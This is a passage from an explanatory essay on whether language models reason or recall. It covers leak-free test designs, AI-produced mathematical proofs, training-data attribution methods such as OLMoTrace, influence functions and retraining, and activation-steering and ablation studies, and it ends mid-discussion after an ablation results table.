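Researchers have begun to build models of this kind, though not mainly to test for discoveries. In 2025 Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models for historical research with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The 1913 version would suit the test, but each model has only four billion weights. If it failed to find general relativity, we would learn very little about what a much larger model could do. Training a larger model also requires more text, and far less text survives from before 1913 than developers use today.

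The main danger is that later text gets into the training data. A library may list a reprint under the date of the first edition, even though the reprint has a modern introduction and footnotes. Developers can also introduce later knowledge when they teach the model to hold a conversation, if they use examples written by people who know what happened later or by models trained on later text.

One way to check for leaks is to ask the model about events after its cutoff. A model with a 1911 cutoff should have no information about the world war that began in 1914. A more sensitive check is to compare the probabilities the model gives to true and false statements about later years. If the true ones consistently get higher probabilities, the training data probably includes later text. A model could still pass both checks despite a leak, because a single misdated physics textbook could expose it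 to general relativity without mentioning the war.

Even with perfectly clean data, the tester may give away the answer. Asking "Could gravity and acceleration be the same thing?" gives the model one of Einstein's central ideas. The tester would have to ask a question that a physicist of 1911 might have asked, such as why Mercury's orbit doesn't quite fit Newton's theory. The tester would also have to decide in advance what counts as success, because hindsight makes it easy to read a vague remark about curved space as a discovery.

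Even if the model succeeded, it would be unclear how much it had to derive. By 1911 Einstein had published the link between gravity and acceleration, Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry, and mathematicians knew how to describe curved spaces. The model would have these ideas in its training data, and Einstein had access to them too. The model would still have to see that they belonged together and then find the equations, which took Einstein several more years.

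### Proofs that nobody had written

Unsolved problems avoid the danger of leaks from the future, because no text can contain a proof that nobody has found. The remaining risk is that someone has already solved the problem and experts overlooked the solution.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model completely solved 63% of the problems. They estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

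The model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Some may have been open only because no expert had spent a week on them, and a model could settle those with standard methods. A problem that many experts had tried hard to solve is a better test of whether a model can do more than apply standard methods.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is one. It concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges one has to walk along to get between its two most distant corners. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter is always at most

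n − d

where n is the number of faces (mathematicians call them facets) and d the number of dimensions. For the cube, this gives 6 − 3 = 3.

As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that the answer is no, by constructing a polyhedron with a diameter of 1.05(n − d). Mathematicians then asked whether the diameter always stays below some polynomial in n and d, such as n² or n³d. They disagreed about the answer, and most wouldn't have bet either way. In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that there are polytopes whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial, even if a walker may cross certain larger faces in a single step. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has verified the result.

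### Which parts of the proof were new

The general plan of the disproof was familiar. To refute a limit on the diameter, one has to show that there are polytopes whose corners are too far apart, and Santos had done that in 2010. Huiberts describes how he got from one example to infinitely many, by taking products. A square is the product of two line segments, and a cube is the product of a square and a segment. When we multiply two polytopes, their numbers of faces, dimensions and diameters all add up. If we multiply k copies of Santos's example, the diameter is therefore

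k × 1.05(n − d) = 1.05(kn − kd)

The product has kn faces and kd dimensions, so its diameter is still only 5% above Hirsch's limit. Repeating this will never make the diameter grow faster than every polynomial. The model must have used something more powerful than Santos's example and products.

That could be a new idea or an unexpected combination of techniques from elsewhere in mathematics. Lean checks whether each step is valid, not whether anyone had used it before, so its verification doesn't help to decide between them. Huiberts accepted the result because of the Lean certificate, without looking at the proof. Only experts who study the proof in detail can say how much of it is new.

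The model also had a lot of earlier work to learn from. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running a 2010 project in which mathematicians tried to settle the question together online. Their failure is good evidence that no proof was available to copy. But they worked in public, so the model may have learned from their partial results and abandoned attempts. Faisal notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (2026) that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the prompt or how far its researchers steered the model. This matters because a good hint from a mathematician could contain the decisive idea. For the October release, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

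Experts have gone further with another result, the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. It holds that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model found a method for which the exponent is, apart from a constant factor,

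n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c.

Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali quickly wrote simpler ones. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) presented an even simpler one. Researchers had studied the hypothesis since 1999 without finding any of these proofs, which suggests that the difficulty lay more in finding the right approach than in developing new techniques. The simpler proofs don't make the first one unoriginal, because a refutation is much easier to find once you know that one exists.

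In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers, which mathematicians have yet to understand. Aaronson is an expert on the theory of computation, and his judgement counts against the view that the papers just apply textbook methods. But it covers hundreds of results at once, and some of the ideas may look less new once specialists have compared them with the literature.

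### Searching for counterexamples

Perhaps models do so well on open problems because they can try enormous numbers of candidates. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed in August that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding counterexamples. A single exception refutes a claim that every object of a certain type has some property. A system like AlexNot could find one by generating and testing objects, without deriving anything of interest.

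This explanation is plausible for some results, but it doesn't fit the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts gives the dimension of the smallest polytope in the construction as 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a figure she got from an AI. No computer could write down the corners of such a shape, let alone measure the distances between them. The model had to prove by argument that the shapes have the required property.

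Gowers also warns that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, we could describe this as refuting the claim that for every number, there is a larger odd number that isn't such a sum. But Vinogradov's work was in proving something about all large odd numbers, not in searching for an exception. In any case, Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the October results, or 21%, as counterexamples.

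### Whether people would pass a stricter test

A model can't have retrieved a proof that nobody had written before, but it may have retrieved every lemma and technique in it. A sceptic could therefore insist that a model reasons from first principles only if it learned none of the proof's important parts from its training data.

Very little human mathematics would pass that test. Santos used products, which every specialist knows. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by building on decades of other people's work, including Kenneth Ribet's proof that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Even Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, a standard example of an original idea, had a forerunner in the work of Paul du Bois-Reymond. If we say these mathematicians reasoned, we can't deny that a model did just because it used known parts.

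It's more reasonable to ask whether the model had a ready method for the whole problem. For many of the 372 problems in the October release, it may have had one that nobody had bothered to apply. This is much less likely for the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, because specialists who knew the standard methods had been trying to settle it for years. Unless OpenAI's researchers supplied the main idea, the disproof is strong evidence that the model derived something it had no ready rule for.

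That conclusion concerns one problem and one unreleased model. It doesn't show how the same model adds 36 and 59 or answers a routine question about medicine.

### A discovery whose novelty is in dispute

We can treat a result as evidence of derivation only if we know it was new to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. In early October nobody knew what the new system does.

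However, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

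Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the company is right, Claude can't have recalled the finding from those conversations. That doesn't rule out Mestre's own suspicion, because a biologist could have pointed the agents in the right direction without seeing the Copenhagen work.

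It's also possible that both groups found the same thing independently. They were studying natural enzymes, and anyone who searches DNA databases in a similar way may find the same ones. In that case Claude did make the discovery, but possibly with standard methods of comparing sequences. The instructions Anthropic gave its agents would show how much guidance they had. One would have to search Claude's training data to find out whether it already knew about the enzymes.

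## Tracing an answer to the training data

Researchers who have a model's training data can look for the documents that contributed to an answer. They can search the data for matching text, estimate how much each document influenced the answer, or retrain the model without certain documents and see what changes. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outside researchers rely on models whose developers have published theirs, such as Pythia and the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI.

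### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of the model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading through that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index built in advance. Each entry in the index is the text from one position onwards, and the entries are sorted as in a dictionary. To find the longest match for the words that start at some point in the answer, the tool looks up where those words would go in the index. The best match must be one of the two neighbouring entries. The tool does this for every starting point, drops matches that lie inside longer ones, and favours long matches with rare words. A typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

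An OLMo model solved a problem from AIME 2024 partly by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The tool found this line of the calculation word for word in the training data. The model may have recalled the line, or it may have applied the standard formula, which produces the same line when 10 and 4 are filled in. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer.

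A failed search is also inconclusive. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but often failed to rank the true source first for longer ones, because each new name broke a long match into short pieces that occur in many documents. Paraphrasing or translating a text would hide its source in the same way.

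### Estimating influence

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its developers had left out a given training document, without the retraining that counterfactual memorisation requires. For a training document z and an answer q,

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(q) is the loss on the answer, which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. Its gradient, ∇L(q), is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. ∇L(z) is the same kind of list for the document. Without H⁻¹, the formula would multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The total is large and positive if the weight changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable.

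H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for some weights being easier to move than others. One document can hardly shift a weight if changing that weight would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, with curvatures of 10 and 1, and the answer's gradient is (1, 1). A document with the gradient (2, 0) has an influence of 1 × 2 / 10 = 0.2. A document with the gradient (0, 2) has an influence of 1 × 2 / 1 = 2. The second document has ten times as much influence, although both gradients are the same size.

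The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert, so researchers approximate it. One common method, EK-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part from much smaller tables. Merullo and colleagues use a closely related method, K-FAC, to edit weights.

The formula also assumes that training has minimized the loss, which is rarely true of language models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets the scores as showing how the trained model would respond if a document were given slightly more weight. This may differ from the effect of leaving the document out and retraining.

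### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple mathematics in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest and how tall it is, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for the result of a calculation like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of the line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers measured the influence of training documents on the whole response.

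Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million training documents, containing about 2.5 billion tokens, because scoring every document for even one question would have taken about as much compute as training the model. They then checked whether the answer to each question appeared in the 500 most influential documents for that question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
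|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the researchers also counted an answer as present if separate documents supplied its steps, for example 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found some of these steps in documents in the sample that were outside the top 500.

The researchers also compared the influence scores across questions. Documents that helped a model calculate one slope tended to help it calculate others. The scores correlated in this way for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for most pairs of factual questions or for questions that required different procedures. We'd expect this pattern if the models had learned a procedure from these documents and applied it to new numbers.

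Similar wording could also make the scores correlate. To check this, the researchers wrote control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. The layout of the written steps did seem to explain part of the effect.

For the slope questions, many of the most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope. Documents that gave the method as code or a formula ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One contained a JavaScript function that calculates (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Individual documents also usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models drew on procedures shown in many documents rather than retrieving these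 answers.

In the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. One might expect the opposite if the model learns procedures from many documents. The researchers think the result could be noise. They also suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it can remember it.

The sample is a more serious weakness. If the models had learned the mathematical answers from a few rare documents, the sample could easily have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the steps they found outside the top 500 support this view. The possibility would be harder to dismiss for a difficult problem that only a few web pages discuss.

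The study is evidence about the boundary between recall and inference. It gives no evidence of first-principles reasoning, because a model trained on documents that state the slope formula could simply apply it.

### Whether influence finds the right documents

This argument depends on influence scores identifying the documents that mattered. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full set of texts and another on the same texts minus the sentences with a certain property. If only the first model got a test item right, it had presumably learned the answer from those sentences. The researchers then counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

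Some of the properties were grammatical, such as that English speakers say "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Others were facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For that fact, a sentence counted as relevant if it mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. To isolate each property, the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one.

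They compared BM25 with three influence methods that approximate the Hessian in different ways. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. The table shows the share of relevant sentences in the top ten for the best influence method, and how BM25 compared.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Lower |
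| "Which girls ran?" (not "Which ran girls?") | At most 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore" (not "I'm playing anymore") | At most 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed texts | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

The comparison for facts is unfair to BM25. The right and wrong versions differ only in the answer, for example France or Germany, so after the subtraction BM25 gives a high score to any sentence that mentions France. It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the right version alone.

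Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two approaches in a model with 8 billion weights. They compressed each document's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which let them score all 160 billion tokens of the training data instead of a sample. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but those weren't always the passages that most affected whether the model gave it. Training the model for one more step on passages chosen by influence raised the probability of the right answer more than training it on passages chosen by BM25.

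Many of the other sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found in the top ten were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to say "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because a step in the calculation gives too much weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

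These results weaken part of Ruis and colleagues' case. Even when a model had learned a fact from a known set of sentences, most of the ten top-ranked texts came from elsewhere, so an answer's absence from the top documents is poor evidence that the model didn't recall it. But Ruis and colleagues used the same method for facts and mathematics and found a large difference. Missed documents could explain that difference only if the method missed relevant ones much more often for mathematics, which the controlled test didn't examine. The test also used far smaller models than Ruis and colleagues did, and Chang and colleagues found that the most influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew.

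### Retraining without chosen documents

Retraining measures the effect of documents directly, and it doesn't have to start from scratch. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restarted OLMo 2 models from a saved point early in training, replaced some of the documents that came next, and trained only as far as the next saved point. They studied facts that the models had originally learned between those two points.

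For a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", the researchers replaced every document that mentioned both Paris and France. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always choosing the most common answer to that type of question. The models stopped learning the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name, which meant changing 17% to 44% of the data. Documents from earlier in training may have helped, or the models may have pieced the facts together from texts that each mentioned only one name.

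When Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch, removing the relevant sentences similarly lowered accuracy on facts by less than four points, from about 20%. So if a model still gives an answer after researchers have removed every document that seems to contain it, we can't conclude that the model worked it out. It may have recalled the answer from sources they didn't recognise, or picked a common name that happened to be right.

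Retraining can also show whether a method finds documents that matter. Nadkarni and colleagues used BM25, a simple text search method, to choose which documents to replace for multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the questions the models had just learned fell by 13 to 42 points, so simple text search can evidently find important documents, at least for factual knowledge.

Influence identified the training sentences that mattered better than BM25 did in the grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and retrained small models. Accuracy typically fell about 12 points further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less. Grammar is more like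 a procedure than a fact is, so the result supports the idea that models learn general skills from texts that don't contain the answer.

Researchers can add documents as well as remove them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted worked solutions to mathematical problems into the training data of a small OLMo 2 model. Each solution had at most 10 steps, but the model later wrote a correct solution with 11. It can't have copied that whole solution from the inserted data, though it could have learned each kind of step there. This is good evidence of rule-based inference, but it is only one example. The model solved about 40% of problems that needed five or six steps.

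In principle, retraining could also test for first-principles reasoning, if researchers removed every document that states a rule but kept the premises from which a model could derive it. *Nothing from Something* (2026) uses this kind of design to test whether a model can discover zero. Its models train on text without numbers or arithmetic symbols, then on arithmetic problems that never include zero, and are tested on problems that do. A correct answer would still need careful interpretation, because ordinary text contains words such as "none" and "empty".

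### Counting how often things occur

Some researchers just count how often the words or numbers in a question occur in the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) found that models multiplied common numbers more accurately than rare ones. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that when models counted the items in a list, their accuracy depended more on how common the correct number was than on how large it was. Training a model to reason at length reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, but still did better when the task or the answer was common.

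The models may have been more accurate on common numbers because they were recalling stored sums, which are more likely to contain those numbers. But they may instead have learned a rule and applied it more reliably to numbers that appeared often in training.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured something closer to stored answers. They counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer occurred in the same training document, and compared this with the probability the model gave to the answer phrase. For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 by their strongest measure. They found no significant correlation for GSM8K, and concluded that models rely more on generalisation for reasoning. The GSM8K result is weak evidence for this, because their Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, which left very little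 successful reasoning to explain.

Models can also use frequency as a shortcut to an answer. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At first, the models chose the country that occurred more often in the training data, which would be France. Later they chose a country by its position in the question, and finally they chose the one with the larger area. When the researchers changed the data so that all countries occurred about equally often, the first phase almost disappeared, so the frequencies had caused it. The much larger OLMo-2 32B model went through the phases in the same order.

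Choosing the more frequent country is a shortcut, distinct from both recalling a stored answer and comparing areas. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the larger country was also the more frequent one, so the shortcut never vanished completely. A model can have both the shortcut and the right procedure, so a correlation with frequency doesn't show that it lacks the procedure.

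### Training on procedures first

A more direct way to study procedures is to teach them to a model before it learns anything else. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on abstract sequences generated by simple programs. Some were correctly nested brackets, and others were lists to sort or reverse. These data contain no facts or answers to ordinary questions.

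The researchers then trained very small models on specific tasks. In one, the model had to find the value that went with a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. Accuracy was 10% without the abstract data and 98% after training on brackets. Models also got better at adding ten-digit numbers written backwards after training on rows of zeros and ones that change according to a fixed rule. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the abstract sequences.

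They also trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, on ordinary text, code and mathematics. Adding abstract sequences that made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the data improved the results. With this preparation, a model could predict ordinary text as well as a model without it, using 55% of the usual amount of text. It needed 67% of the usual amount of data for code and 86% for mathematics.

Since the sequences contained no answers, the models can't have benefited from memorizing answers. They must have learned something more general, and the shuffling experiment suggests that it depended on the structure of the procedures. This makes it more plausible that the Command R models learned a method from documents about slopes. But the small models were later trained on each task, and a model can predict text better without reasoning better. The experiment doesn't show how a prepared model reaches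 any particular answer.

### A rule or many similar cases

Suppose a model's answer to 36 + 59 depends slightly on each of thousands of documents containing other sums. We'd expect this if the model had learned from them how to carry, but also if it answers by similarity and settles on 95 because it has stored 94 for 36 + 58 and 96 for 36 + 60. In both cases, no single document matters much, and the same documents affect many different sums. The correlations between slope questions are therefore evidence against recall of whole answers, but not against pattern matching of this kind.

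The content of the influential documents might help to distinguish similarity from the use of a rule. If sums with nearby numbers had the most influence, similarity would be the better explanation. If sums that involved carrying had influence regardless of their size, a rule would be more likely. Ruis and colleagues got mixed results. The influential documents often contained similar arithmetic with much larger or smaller numbers, but for slopes and linear equations they often contained numbers similar to those in the question.

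Even a clear pattern would only show which documents shaped the weights. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat which data contributed to an ability and how the data shaped the model's computation as separate questions, and argue that each needs its own evidence.

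## Finding and removing the parts of a model tied to recall

Researchers who can read a model's activations can look for signs of recall while the model works on a question. They usually compare activations on questions that seem to need memory with those on questions that seem to need reasoning. If they find a difference, they can alter it or switch off the parts of the model that produce it, then see which abilities get worse. Nearly all of this work concerns the boundary between recall and inference.

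### A direction between two groups of questions

Hong and colleagues looked for a difference in the residual stream at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its answer. At each layer, they averaged the vectors for many reasoning questions and subtracted the average for many memory questions:

r = (mean of h over reasoning questions) − (mean of h over memory questions)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 1) for memory questions. Then r would be (2, 0), and only the first number would help tell the groups apart. How far a new question's vector extends along r, called its projection, shows which group the question resembles.

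The reasoning group included GSM8K and translations of its problems into other languages. The memory group included PopQA, a set of factual questions, and humanities questions from a Chinese benchmark. The researchers divided the MMLU-Pro benchmark by having GPT-4o rate each question from 0 for pure recall to 1 for multi-step reasoning. Questions rated above 0.5 went into the reasoning group.

The direction separated the two groups in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, across subjects and languages. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's rating of a question and the question's projection onto the direction was 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming problems fell near the middle, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that they need both memory and reasoning.

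These correlations are less impressive given how GPT-4o rated the questions. It was instructed to add 0.5 if a question contains numbers and 0.3 for each calculation step, and to subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks. By these rules, "What is 36 + 59?" scores 0.8 even for a model that has stored the answer. In one example in the instructions, a legal question scores only 0.35, although it is described as requiring multi-step reasoning. A direction that only tracked numbers and calculations would therefore correlate well with the ratings. Three of the researchers rated 100 questions themselves and agreed closely with GPT-4o, but they followed the same instructions.

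### Steering along the direction

To find out whether the direction affects a model's answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model was working:

h′ = h + αr

A positive α pushes the activations towards those of typical reasoning questions, and a negative α towards those of typical memory questions. The researchers used positive values for the reasoning group and negative values for the memory group, and chose the size of α using separate validation questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

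| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory part | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Steering clearly changed the models' answers, mostly for the better, but it's less clear that it made them reason more. OLMo2-7B scored only 11.5% on GSM8K in this experiment, whereas Merullo and colleagues measured 67.5% for the same model. Most of its failures here therefore probably came from the test setup, perhaps from the limit of 200 tokens per answer. If so, steering could have raised some scores just by getting a model to state its answer sooner or in the expected form. The researchers also compared steered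 models only with unsteered ones, so we don't know how much steering in a random direction would have helped after the same tuning.

A further test used 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had got wrong and whose projections disagreed with their ratings. Steering raised accuracy on these from 0 to 21%. But accuracy couldn't have fallen, since the model had got every question wrong, and picking at random among the ten options would have raised it to 10%.

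The most useful experiment for our purposes compared GSM8K questions with versions from GSM-Symbolic, which change the names and numbers. When the researchers steered the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the new versions than on the originals. A small amount of this steering even slightly improved accuracy on the originals. The two sets have nearly the same wording and need the same methods, but the models may have seen the originals in training. We'd expect these results if the models partly recalled the original answers. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred from the accuracy pattern that the original questions had leaked into the training data and didn't search the data for them.

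### The kind of question and the way of answering it

The main objection to the reasoning direction is that it may only show what a question is about. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, examined this in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. At first, the mathematics problems were so much longer that length alone identified a question's group 96.5% of the time, so Nabi matched the two groups for length. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted the group after this matching.

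| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length of the question | 65% |
| Word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily | 96% |
| Projection onto one direction | 99.75% |
| All 1,024 numbers in the activation vector | 99.75% |
| All 1,024 numbers, trained on shuffled labels | 49% |

At the best layer, the projections of the two groups barely overlapped. A single direction separated them as well as the whole vector did, which agrees with Hong and colleagues. But a program that only counts words also got 96% right. Words such as "each" and "total" may be enough to identify a school mathematics problem.

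Nabi then recalculated the direction in a public version of the model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Averaged over the layers, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. In one layer it was only 0.17. The new direction still separated the groups almost perfectly.

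So the model kept the information but represented it differently. The two directions were still related, since random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The activations for individual questions had also shifted a great deal, so the change wasn't specific to this direction. Still, a researcher can't assume that a direction measured once will work after more training. This matters for DiRL, a training method that keeps such a direction fixed during reinforcement learning. Nabi points out that the direction could still be useful there, because a rough guide may be enough. Nabi studied only one small model and one retrained version of it, and didn't test whether the direction affects the answers.

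Even a perfectly stable direction wouldn't show how a model reached a particular answer. Two models could both answer 95 to "36 + 59 =", one by retrieving a stored answer and the other by adding the digits and carrying. Both would have to identify the question as a sum, the first to find the right entry and the second to start adding, so their activations at the equals sign could resemble those for other arithmetic questions. Similarly, a model that can recite most of GSM8K would still process the questions in it as school mathematics. The groups in these experiments differ in topic, vocabulary and form of answer, and a direction calculated from their averages mixes all these differences.

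The best control would keep the question the same and change how the model answers it. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model on a set of sums with their answers and another copy on different sums. If the direction tracks recall, the two copies should differ on the first set. An easier control is to compare questions that share words, such as "What is 1,969 + 12?" and "What happened in 1969?" Researchers can also calculate the direction from some subjects and test it on others, but Hong's direction already passes a version of that test and could still be tracking numbers.

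Steering needs a control too, because pushing a model's activations in any direction may change its answers. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that a direction between different modes of reasoning had no more effect on a model than random directions of the same size (p = 0.286). It attributes the separation between the modes to task format. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 for steering, while another reached 0.530. Finding information in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

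### A signal for memorised text

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) came closer to finding a signal for recall itself, because it grouped texts by whether the model could reproduce them from memory. Pythia-70M, for example, can reproduce the opening of a common software licence almost word for word. Rupa and Andy paired each memorised text with a paraphrase in the same style, which the model couldn't reproduce. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on all but one pair and tested it on the remaining pair. To succeed, the probe had to rely on something that memorised texts have in common.

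It could also succeed because originals and paraphrases differ in style. They therefore trained a second probe to distinguish between two paraphrases, neither of them memorised, and subtracted its accuracy:

gap = accuracy (original against paraphrase) − accuracy (paraphrase against paraphrase)

The average gap across layers was 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. The subtraction made a large difference, since the probe distinguished the two paraphrases about 80% of the time in the middle layers of Mistral-7B. Another control, an untrained Pythia-70M with random weights, had a gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model in the same test. So much of the signal seems to come from the texts themselves, and the rest is probably related to memorisation.

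Removing the direction that the probe relied on from one layer of Pythia-70M reduced the gap in that layer from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model continued to recite. The probability it gave to each correct token fell by about 11% at most. When a small model was trained to stop reciting a sentence, using five published methods, a probe could still identify the memorised text perfectly. Finding a signal that identifies memorised text therefore isn't good evidence that a particular answer came from recall.

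### Switching off components

A more direct test is ablation, which means removing or silencing part of a model to see which abilities suffer. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) used 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. The researchers recorded the activity of every layer, attention head and MLP neuron, and identified those that responded differently to the two kinds of prompt. They classed 239 heads as specialised in recall and 219 as specialised in reasoning. They then silenced the components linked to each kind of prompt, or replaced their activity.

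| Components disabled | Change in recall accuracy | Change in reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

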